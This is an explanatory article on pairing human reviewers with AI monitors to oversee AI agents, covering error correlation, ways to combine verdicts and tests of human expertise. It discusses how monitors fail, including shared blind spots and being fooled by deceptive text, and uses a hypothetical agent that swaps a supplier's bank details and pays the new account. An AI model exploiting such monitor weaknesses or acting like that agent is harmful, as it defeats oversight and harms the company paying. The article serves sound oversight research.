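# Designing human and AI oversight teams around complementary strengths

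## When a person adds value to an AI monitor

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system judge more accurately together than either does alone. In AI safety, they usually judge another AI system's work, including whether its answer is true, whether it followed its instructions, and whether it did something harmful. An AI monitor is an AI system that judges another AI system's outputs or actions. A reviewer is a person who judges the same outputs or actions, with or without help from an AI. Developers hope reviewers will catch what the monitor misses, and sometimes reviewers do. But a reviewer can also overrule the monitor when it is right, and if this happens too often, the team is less accurate than the monitor alone.

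Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) access to its accounts and asks it to pay the month's invoices. The agent produces a transcript, a log of the emails it opened, the commands it issued and their results. At step 212 of 400, it replaces a supplier's bank details and pays the new account. The AI monitor classifies the transcript as harmful or harmless, often with a confidence score. It might classify this one as harmless because an earlier email seemed to authorise the change. A reviewer from the accounts department might flag the payment because they know this supplier confirms such changes only by telephone, but they might also miss it if they start skimming at step 150.

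Developers depend on verdicts of this kind throughout a model's development and use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely, so a mistaken rating reinforces the wrong behaviour. Before release, developers use verdicts on test transcripts to estimate how often the model misbehaves. After release, a verdict can stop an action or start an investigation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that all of this ultimately depends on human judgement, and that people are becoming the weak link as outputs grow longer and more complex. Under time pressure they make errors, which training then builds into the system.

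In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to keep people in oversight, though they accept that AI overseers are often more effective. Using only AI monitors would also ease the problem of scale. But an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Deceptive text can fool it, and its stated confidence may not match its accuracy. Some verdicts also depend on what people want, which an AI system cannot reliably work out in situations unlike those in its training data.

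The worry about blind spots is a claim about which cases the person and the AI monitor each get wrong, and counting those errors is a simple way to test it. Counting works less well for value judgements, because it requires a correct answer to score both judges against, and people's own considered views are part of what makes an answer to a question of value correct.

### The four joint outcomes

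In a hypothetical example, an AI monitor and a human reviewer each judge the same 100 transcripts without seeing the other's verdicts. An investigation later establishes which verdicts were correct.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| AI monitor wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The AI monitor is right on 60 + 20 = 80 cases and the reviewer on 60 + 10 = 70. Despite the lower total, the reviewer could add value, because they are right on 10 cases that the monitor gets wrong. Shi and colleagues call the share of such cases the opportunity, here 10%. The override risk is the share of cases where the monitor is right and the reviewer is wrong, here 20%.

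Now imagine a chooser who always picks the right verdict whenever either judge has it. This oracle fails only on the 10 cases that both judges get wrong, so its accuracy, the oracle ceiling, is 90%. There are two ways to arrive at that number. Starting from the AI monitor, the oracle adds the opportunity: 80 + 10. Starting from the reviewer, it adds the override risk: 70 + 20. In general, if a is the AI's accuracy, h the person's, Ω the opportunity and R the override risk, then

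ceiling = a + Ω = h + R.

The oracle's gain over the AI is therefore Ω, and its gain over the person is R. The oracle gains less over the better member, so a team that chooses between the two verdicts can beat its better member by at most the smaller of Ω and R, which here is 10 points. The same equation gives a − h = R − Ω, so whenever the AI monitor is more accurate than the person, the opportunity Ω is smaller than R and sets the limit.

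Training can therefore raise a reviewer's accuracy without raising the ceiling. Suppose a course teaches the reviewer to get 10 of the 20 override-risk cases right. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the ceiling stays at 90% because the monitor already got those cases right. A course that teaches the reviewer to solve 5 of the 10 cases that both judges get wrong raises the reviewer's accuracy only to 75%, but it raises the ceiling to 95%.

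A real team needs some way of deciding when the reviewer's verdict replaces the monitor's, because it has no oracle. Shi and colleagues calculate the resulting accuracy by taking the AI's own accuracy, adding the opportunity cases on which the reviewer prevails, and subtracting the override-risk cases on which the reviewer prevails. If the reviewer always prevails, the team scores 80 + 10 − 20 = 70. If a coin toss settles each disagreement, it scores 80 + 5 − 10 = 75 on average, still below the monitor alone. A team that follows the reviewer on 8 of the 10 opportunity cases and only 3 of the 20 override-risk cases scores 85. The 10% opportunity therefore improves accuracy only if someone can tell those 10 cases from the other 20.

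The two accuracies alone don't determine the opportunity. If a monitor is right on 80% of cases and a reviewer on 70%, the opportunity is zero when the reviewer also fails on every case the monitor gets wrong, and 20% when they never fail together. Where a pair falls in that range depends on their error correlation, which is how much they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

The oracle ceiling limits teams that choose between two finished verdicts, but not teams that discuss the case. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical set of 25 decisions, on which the AI makes 13 errors and the person 15, with 5 errors in common. Choosing perfectly between their answers would remove 8 of the AI's 13 errors. The other 5 can be corrected only if the two produce an answer that neither had at the start. For example,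 a radiologist might conclude "malignant" and an AI "no cancer" when the tumour is benign, and each might hold evidence that would lead the other to the right answer. In the hypothetical set, the team corrects 3 of the 8 errors and 3 of the 5, but it also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone had right, which leaves 9 errors. Teams have less scope to correct shared errors when the only verdicts are harmful and harmless, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same verdict and would have to overturn their own unanimous view.

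### Complementarity and augmentation

A team can be more accurate than the person alone without being more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the reviewer, with the monitor's help, now gets 76 of the 100 transcripts right, compared with 70 for the reviewer alone and 80 for the monitor alone. This is augmentation, which means the person is more accurate with AI help than without it. Complementarity requires the team to beat its better member, so here the team would have to get more than 80 transcripts right.

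Reports of successful human-AI teams often blur augmentation and complementarity. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which an AI explained its recommendations to a person. The explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would generally have done better. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls complementarity "synergy" and sets two conditions for it. The final decision must be more accurate than the person's own, and it must be more accurate than the AI's own. Augmentation meets the first condition but may fail the second.

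The standard that applies depends on the alternative. Where law or ethics requires a person to make the decision, as when a judge decides on bail, the AI could not act alone, so augmentation is a real gain. But if a developer already runs an AI monitor, augmentation does not justify hiring human reviewers, at least on grounds of accuracy.

### Misses, false alarms and the three ways to combine verdicts

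Accuracy counts every error the same, but a monitor's two kinds of error have very different consequences. A miss is passing a harmful transcript, and a false alarm is flagging a harmless one. If 20 of the 100 transcripts are harmful, the joint outcomes might divide as follows.

| | Harmful (20) | Harmless (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8 | 52 |
| Only the AI monitor right | 5 | 15 |
| Only the reviewer right | 4 | 6 |
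| Neither right | 3 | 7 |

The monitor catches 13 of the 20 harmful transcripts and raises 13 false alarms. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a monitor that never flags anything, since 80 of the 100 transcripts are harmless. Accuracy becomes a less useful measure of a monitor's ability to find harm as harm gets rarer.

A team can combine two verdicts in three basic ways. It can flag a transcript if either judge flags it, flag it only if both do, or let one judge decide, whether that is the same judge every time or whichever one seems more reliable on the case at hand. Campagner and colleagues call the first rule diagnostic alertness and the second diagnostic skepticism. When the judges agree, every rule gives their shared verdict, so the rules differ only in how they settle the 30 disagreements.

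| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor always decides | 7 | 13 | 80% |
| Reviewer always decides | 8 | 22 | 70% |
| Either may flag | 3 | 28 | 69% |
| Both must flag | 12 | 7 | 81% |
| Oracle chooses the judge case by case | 3 | 7 | 90% |

The both-must-flag team achieves complementarity by the definition above, because its 81% accuracy is higher than either member's. But it misses 12 of the 20 harmful transcripts, while the monitor alone misses 7. The either-may-flag team is less accurate than either of its members but misses only 3. Most people would prefer the either-may-flag team for overseeing an agent that can send money to strangers, despite its lower accuracy.

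The best choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one miss does as much damage as k false alarms, the total damage, measured in false alarms, is 7k + 13 for the monitor alone, 3k + 28 for the either-may-flag team, and 12k + 7 for the both-must-flag team. Letting either judge flag is better than using the monitor alone when k is above 3.75, and requiring both to flag is better only when k is below 1.2. Between those values the reviewer adds nothing under either rule, though a good enough case-by-case choice could still help. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages and the work of following up flags. That work is considerable here because the either-may-flag team flags 45 of every 100 transcripts, compared with 26 for the monitor alone.

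The share of harmful cases also matters. Campagner and colleagues observe that requiring both judges to agree before flagging can raise accuracy when the condition they are looking for is rare, because most possible errors are then false alarms. They add that letting either judge flag can raise accuracy when the condition is common. The either-may-flag team matches the oracle's 3 misses and the both-must-flag team matches its 7 false alarms, but only a case-by-case choice could achieve both.

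### Origins of the idea

The argument for keeping a person beside a more accurate formula is older than modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and largely favoured the formulas, but he allowed for an exception. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, it would be unreasonable to stick with the formula. In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, just as the reviewer knew that the supplier confirms its bank details by telephone.

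Hemmer and colleagues would class this as information asymmetry, one of their two sources of complementarity. The other is capability asymmetry, where both judges have the same information but process it differently. A reviewer who reads only the transcript that the monitor has already processed has no extra information about the case, so any advantage must come from background knowledge or a different way of reading.

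Campagner and colleagues turn Meehl's example into a condition on the joint outcomes. The person must sometimes catch a case that the algorithm wrongly passed and sometimes clear one that it wrongly flagged. In the invented numbers, these are the 4 harmful and 6 harmless transcripts that only the reviewer gets right. This condition is weak because it requires only that such cases exist. People also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions like Meehl's broken leg. The person's interventions help on balance only if the algorithm is wrong more often than right in the cases where the team sides with the person against it.

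Research on human-computer interaction later supplied the standard of comparison. A team achieves what Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance when it outperforms both of its members. Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the idea to AI oversight in 2024. That July, the talk *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) presented AI assistance for human raters as an approach to overseeing AI. In December, the post *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made complementarity itself the goal. The full paper, also titled *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on checking facts in AI-written sentences. It distinguishes two mechanisms. Hybridisation, or routing, combines the judgements of people and AI systems that have worked in isolation, according to which is more likely to be right on each case. Rater assistance gives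 the person an AI's criticism or evidence before they answer, which may make them better informed but means they no longer judge in isolation.

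## How shared errors limit what a second reviewer adds

Developers can add a second AI monitor or a human reviewer to catch what the first AI monitor misses. The better choice depends on how often each one errs and how strongly its errors correlate with the first monitor's. A short formula uses these two quantities to calculate the share of harmful cases that the first monitor and the second reviewer both miss.

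### The joint-miss formula

Let m₁ and m₂ be two judges' miss rates, as shares of the harmful cases. Under the either-may-flag rule, a harmful case gets through only when both miss it. The rate at which that happens is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The product m₁m₂ is the rate at which both judges would miss a case if their misses were unrelated. The second term adjusts that rate for correlation between their misses. In that term, φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables: whether the first judge missed the case and whether the second did. It is zero when the misses are unrelated, positive when they tend to coincide, and negative when each judge tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation.

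Two AI monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases would both miss only 1% of them if their errors were independent. With φ = 0.6, which is close to some of the measurements below, the correlation between their errors adds 0.6 × 0.09 = 5.4 percentage points, so both miss 6.4%. The table compares adding the second AI monitor with adding a person who misses 40% of harmful cases.

| Second judge | φ with the first monitor | Missed by both | Share of the first monitor's misses caught |
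|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor that misses 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| Person who misses 40% | 0 | 4.0% | 60% |
| Same person | 0.16 | 6.4% | 36% |
| Same person | 0.3 | 8.4% | 16% |
| Same person | 0.41 | 10.0% | 0% |

Although the person misses four times as often as the second monitor, the person is the better addition as long as the correlation (φ) between their misses and the first monitor's stays below about 0.16. At about 0.41, the person misses everything the first monitor misses, so adding them catches nothing more.

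False alarms change the comparison. Under the either-may-flag rule, the team's false-alarm rate is the sum of the two judges' rates minus the share of harmless cases that both flag. Suppose each AI monitor flags 1% of harmless cases and the person flags 5%. Two monitors together flag about 1.4% if φ is 0.6 here too, while one monitor and an independent person flag about 6%. Among 10,000 transcripts of which 100 are harmful, the two-monitor team misses about 6 harmful ones and raises about 140 false alarms, while the team with the person misses 4 and raises about 590. Choosing the person therefore adds nearly 190 false alarms for each additional harmful transcript caught. A developer might accept that many for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that drafts emails.

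### Why φ values are hard to compare

φ can reach 1 only if the two judges have the same error rate. Otherwise the worse judge must make some errors alone. If m₁ is the lower of the two miss rates, the highest possible value is

φ_max = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁))).

For miss rates of 10% and 40% this comes to 0.41, which is why the table stops there. The benefit of a second reviewer at a φ of 0.3 therefore depends on both miss rates. If two monitors each miss 10%, 3.7% of cases are missed by both, so the second monitor catches nearly two-thirds of the first one's misses. If the monitor misses 10% and the person misses 40%, the person catches only about one-sixth of the monitor's misses. A low φ between people and a model may reflect unequal error rates as much as different blind spots, and a reader needs both error rates to tell.

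The φ in the formula is also for harmful cases alone, whereas published figures usually pool every kind of error. In the previous section's 100 hypothetical transcripts, the monitor's and reviewer's errors correlate at 0.22 over all cases, but at 0.26 on the harmless ones and only 0.04 on the harmful ones. A developer who put 0.22 into the formula would expect both judges to miss 19% of harmful cases, but they actually miss 15%.

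Difficulty alone can produce a high φ. Suppose a fifth of harmful cases are hard, and two monitors each independently miss half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each misses 10% of harmful cases overall, both miss 5%, and φ is 0.44. If the correlation came from a common blind spot instead, 5% would still get through, but the remedy would differ. A third monitor of the same kind would catch half of the remaining cases if difficulty caused the misses, but none if all three monitors lacked the same fact.

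### What makes errors differ or coincide

A judge can have private information, as the doctor did in Meehl's broken-leg case, and still predict badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small model. An outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The algorithm sees only X. The expert sees both but uses them crudely, adding 1 for each positive quantity and subtracting 1 for each negative one. If X is 6 in two cases, and U is 2 in the first and −2 in the second, the outcomes without noise are 8 and 4. The algorithm predicts 6 both times and is off by 2. The expert predicts 2 and 0 and is off by 6 and 4. The expert does worse in both cases, but only the expert can tell that the first outcome will be higher.

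A person may also notice something in the transcript that the monitor misses. That advantage is less secure than having private information, because a better model might learn the same skill.

Language models can make the same errors because they learn from overlapping text and because their developers train and test them in similar ways, but how much each factor contributes is unknown. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training, overly literal reading and conventions that the grading instructions left unstated could each explain the overlap, but the data could not separate these explanations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested one possible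 cause directly by fine-tuning three small models on preference data. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training did not produce the much higher correlations the study found among leading models. The test was small, with about 200 training examples and a single random seed.

Even very different reviewers can make the same mistake when they rely on the same evidence. If the monitor and the reviewer both rely on the agent's own summary of its work, and the summary omits the changed bank details, both will probably approve the payment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of an AI's signal on its own from its joint value with what the person already knows. Better benchmark scores are evidence that the AI's own value is rising, but the joint value is what matters for a person using the AI.

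### How far language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of the mistakes different models make. It used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the second with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

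Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Models also favour certain answer positions regardless of content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by shuffling each model's own wrong answers among the questions. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model still chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed (67%), about twice the 31% rate after shuffling. However, 15 questions is a very small sample.

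For oversight, the larger problem is that this measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong models must give the same answer, so the figure would be 100% for any pair. φ does reflect how much their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated φ for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average φ was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

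According to a formula from survey statistics, k judges with an average correlation of φ carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average estimates an error rate. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, as Hossain and colleagues point out.

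Buying monitors from different companies leaves much of their shared error in place. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family correlated at about 0.44 and models from different families at 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer and a shared base architecture each raised agreement on wrong answers by roughly 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, but most of the agreement remained without either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Their errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after a correction for extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Asking one model the same question repeatedly didn't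 help much either, because all its answers carried the same error.

Capability seems to increase the overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the group, the more alike its members' mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, starts from the agreement between two models, subtracts what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the most that agreement could exceed that level:

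CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it counts two models that fail in different ways as disagreeing, whereas φ counts them as failing together. This is an advantage for CAPA on multiple-choice tests, but it disappears when there are only two verdicts. Kohli prefers φ to measures of this family because they mix the dependence between errors with how often errors occur. The joint-miss formula also uses φ.

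Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models when they chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, the errors correlated at only 0.21.

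The average correlation between leading and small models was just 0.07. Unequal error rates partly explain the low figure. The six leading models in the study erred on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%, which caps φ at about 0.49, but 0.07 is far below that cap. Putting these averages into the joint formula shows that a leading model and a small one are both wrong on roughly 4.8% of pairs, and two leading models on roughly 5.3%. A small model is therefore about as good a safeguard against shared errors as a second leading model, despite having three times the error rate. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A vote among only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate still, at 93.3%.

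Correlated errors also matter between a monitor and the system it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for the models' actual accuracy. A judge that would have made the same mistake tends to mark it correct, so an AI monitor may be most likely to miss the errors that similar models typically make.

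### Objections to the measurements

Several of these numbers could overstate how much the models share, for example because some items are hard for every model. But the studies that checked found that difficulty explained little. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and this accounted for 7–14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each pair, and the correlation among leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Neither check is decisive, because what is hard for people or small models may not be what is hard for leading ones.

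Errors in the answer key are a more serious concern when judges are very accurate. Suppose two judges err independently on 4% of cases and are scored against a key that is also wrong on 4%. When the key is wrong, both judges are usually right, so both are marked wrong. Each then appears to be 92% accurate, and their errors appear to correlate at 0.46, although their actual errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had little effect on results for their small models, but those models are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. The small-model estimation study audited its key and flagged 5.5% of questions. Removing them changed the shared error by about 5%, so bad labels were not its main source there. A developer measuring φ between two strong monitors should recheck by hand the cases that both supposedly got wrong.

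The format of a test can also create shared patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined why models tend to get the same groups of questions right or wrong. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern among 24 models was a preference for particular answer letters, and it came mostly from a single small model. This somewhat weakens multiple-choice evidence of shared errors, but it can't explain correlated errors on tasks without answer letters.

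People's errors seem less correlated with one another, and with models' errors, than models' errors are with each other. The formula that gave Kohli's models about two effective votes gave ten people four to six, although the calculation scored people against the majority view of those same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and models judged whether 999 images were real or synthetic, and the models' correctness correlated at 0.66–0.84 with one another and at 0.26–0.34 with people's. Shi and colleagues report a narrower gap on safety tasks, where φ was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. The people and models in that study had similar error rates,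 so many errors could still be corrected at a φ of 0.41. With miss rates like those in the worked example, people would add nothing at the same φ.

### Testing whether people know something the model lacks

A developer can measure φ directly by having the monitor and the reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts, then establishing the right answers some other way. Harmful cases that the monitor misses are scarce. If it misses 10%, a test set of 100 harmful cases contains only 10 misses. A reviewer who catches 6 of those 10 could have a true catch rate from about 26% to 88%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 90 misses, or about 900 harmful cases. Teams that can't collect that many could deliberately gather known misses, but the reviewers' results would then apply only to similar misses.

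#### The test for human expertise

Alur and colleagues ask whether an expert's judgements contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. They look for pairs of cases that are identical in every recorded respect. If the expert has nothing to add, it shouldn't matter which judgement goes with which case. They swap the judgements within each pair at random, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the swapped judgements do at least as well as the originals. If that almost never happens, the expert must be using information that isn't in the recorded data.

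They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score used nine recorded characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin. The doctors were avoiding dangerous discharges: they admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who needed admission. The most accurate cut-off on the score would have admitted 73% of those who needed it, but 79% of its decisions would have been correct, against 55% of the doctors'.

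The test then matched 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics. In most pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions changed nothing, because they had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44 pairs where a swap did matter, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent home the one who didn't. Such a split would almost never occur by chance. The doctors may have known, for instance, whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

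For oversight, the test needs independent human verdicts, verified outcomes and closely matched cases. No two long transcripts are identical, but Alur and colleagues note that cases can be matched on a model's prediction instead of the recorded data. A developer could therefore pair transcripts that received the same score from the monitor. A positive result would then show only that reviewers add information beyond that score, and a better monitor might find the same information in the transcript. Two follow-up papers look for groups of cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully separate. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) shows that people can improve predictions on some of these groups even where algorithms are better on average, and that these groups can be identified in advance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*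 (2024) adds that the choice of model class changes what one can conclude about human expertise from the result.

The test can be misleading if the expert's decision influences the recorded outcome. If developers investigate only the transcripts that reviewers flag, they will find harm mainly among those, and the reviewers will seem better at predicting harm than they are. Developers therefore need to investigate a random sample of unflagged transcripts in the same way. A negative result may also just reflect too few informative pairs, and a positive result doesn't show how useful the extra information is.

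#### The value of unused information

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to measure what a second reviewer adds. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals occurs with each outcome and always picks the best action. The value of a new signal is how much it raises this decision-maker's expected payoff compared with having the existing decisions alone. The signal can be the reviewer's verdicts added to the monitor's, the monitor's added to the reviewer's, or a feature of the case that perhaps neither used.

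In the hypothetical 100 transcripts, with one point for each correct verdict, an ideal user of the monitor's verdicts alone scores 80. With both judges' verdicts, the best policy, the both-must-flag rule, scores 81. The reviewer's verdicts add only one point, although the opportunity is ten, because the verdicts alone don't show which disagreements the reviewer has right. If a miss instead counts as much as five false alarms, the either-may-flag rule is best, and the total penalty falls from 48 to 43. Reviewers' confidence ratings or written reasons could add further value if they helped to separate good objections from bad ones.

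*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses real data to estimate the value of a new signal. It trains two predictors of the outcome, one on the existing decisions and one on those decisions plus the signal. This requires verified outcomes, independent decisions from both judges, and an agreed weight for every kind of error. On chest X-rays, radiologists' reports added information to each of five AI models, and each model added information to the reports. In an experiment with 421 people estimating house prices, two AI models were about equally accurate, but one used features that people couldn't interpret, so it offered more information that their own estimates lacked. That information was worth nearly twice as much as the other model's, yet the model reduced people's average error by only 6.2 percentage points,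 compared with 6.0 for the other.

That small difference points to the measure's main weakness as a forecast. It gives the most an ideal user could gain, and real teams may gain far less. The predictors can also fit noise, so they need testing on fresh cases. Checking signals one at a time can miss useful combinations. For example, a changed bank account or an unfamiliar sender may be harmless alone, but the two together point to fraud.

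Guo and colleagues also analysed data from people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

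## When a less accurate person still improves a more accurate AI

A reviewer who is less accurate overall than the AI monitor can still improve the team by contributing information the monitor lacks, but only if the team gives their judgement the right amount of influence. This is easiest to see with numerical scores, because the team can move a score slightly towards the reviewer's, whereas it can only accept or reject a verdict.

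### Weighting two risk scores

Suppose the monitor and the reviewer each score a transcript's risk from 0 to 100 without seeing the other's score. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of σA and the reviewer's have one of σH. The correlation between the two sets of errors is ρ, which takes account of their size and direction, whereas φ only records whether two judges are wrong together. If the team gives the reviewer's score a weight of w and the monitor's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of its errors is

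V(w) = (1 − w)²σA² + w²σH² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσH.

With no weight on the reviewer, V is σA², the AI's own error variance. As w rises from zero, V initially changes at a rate of −2σA(σA − ρσH). A little weight on the reviewer therefore reduces the error whenever

ρ < σA/σH.

V is lowest where its rate of change is zero, which gives the best weight:

w* = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH).

John Bates and Clive Granger introduced this way of weighting two forecasts in 1969. The table applies it to a reviewer whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's (σA = 1 and σH = 2), so the AI's error variance is 1 and the reviewer's is 4.

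| ρ | Best weight on the reviewer | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.93 | 1.95 |

If the errors are independent, the reviewer, though much weaker, still removes a fifth of the AI's error variance. At a correlation of 0.25 the reduction falls to about 6%, and at 0.5 it disappears. A plain average is worse than the AI alone in every row.

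The negative weight in the last row results from how the errors move together. At a correlation of 0.7, when the AI's score is one point too high, the reviewer's is on average 1.4 points too high. A reviewer's score above the AI's is therefore a sign that both are too high, and the best estimate is below the AI's score. Few teams would want to act on this, since it means lowering a transcript's risk score because the reviewer was more worried than the AI.

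The weight doesn't have to be exact, since any weight between zero and 2w* beats the AI alone. A larger weight makes the team worse than the AI alone, and a developer could set the weight too high because ρ has to be estimated from cases with known answers. With 100 such cases, an estimate of 0.25 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.43. If the true correlation were that high, a reviewer weight of 0.125 would make the team slightly worse than the AI alone. The developer also needs those cases to check for bias. If a reviewer consistently scores 10 points too high, the team can subtract 10 before combining the scores.

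### When a person is a better addition than a second AI

Being more accurate than one AI is a low standard for a human–AI pair if the developer could add a second AI instead of the person. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the pair to be more accurate than either two AIs or two people.

The 145 participants sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. The researchers made 4,800 pictures by distorting each of 1,200 images at four levels. Participants made nearly 29,000 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. The researchers also retrained five image-recognition networks to varying degrees, so that some versions classified the same pictures more accurately than people and others less accurately.

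In their model, each judge has an internal score for every category. The true category scores higher on average, but random noise sometimes pushes another category above it. The two judges' noise can be correlated. A network outputs all its scores, but a person gives only a choice and a confidence rating, so the model infers the person's scores from those. It estimates the correlation and each judge's ability from pictures with known answers, then calculates the most probable category for new ones.

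The model also gives a formula for when a person is the better partner. Let d be a judge's separation, which is how far the true category's average score stands above the others', measured in standard deviations of the noise. Two equally good AIs whose noise correlates at ρ have a joint separation of d√(2/(1 + ρ)). For a person and an AI it is

√((dH² + dM² − 2ρdHdM) / (1 − ρ²)),

where dH is the person's separation, dM is the AI's and ρ is now the correlation between the person and the AI. The pair with the larger joint separation is more accurate.

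In the data, the correlation was roughly 0.33–0.4 between people and networks and about 0.7 between two networks. With values of 0.33 and 0.71, the formula implies that two networks, each 90% accurate, reach about 93.5% together. A person paired with one of these networks does equally well if the person is about 69% accurate alone. The person can therefore be wrong three times as often as the second network and still help as much. If the person's noise were uncorrelated with the network's, even 36% accuracy would be enough. The acceptable gap narrows as the networks improve. When the networks are 98% accurate, the person needs to be roughly 85% accurate.

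Steyvers and colleagues compared the prediction with 320 combinations of networks, retraining and distortion. They say a mixed pair can tolerate only a relatively narrow range of differences in accuracy. The networks are old. Shi and colleagues' φ values for safety tasks suggest that people have a smaller advantage when paired with language models, although φ and ρ are not directly comparable.

Confidence ratings contributed to the gains. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were 74.8% accurate when the model used both judges' confidence and corrected for each one's habitual mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it did neither.

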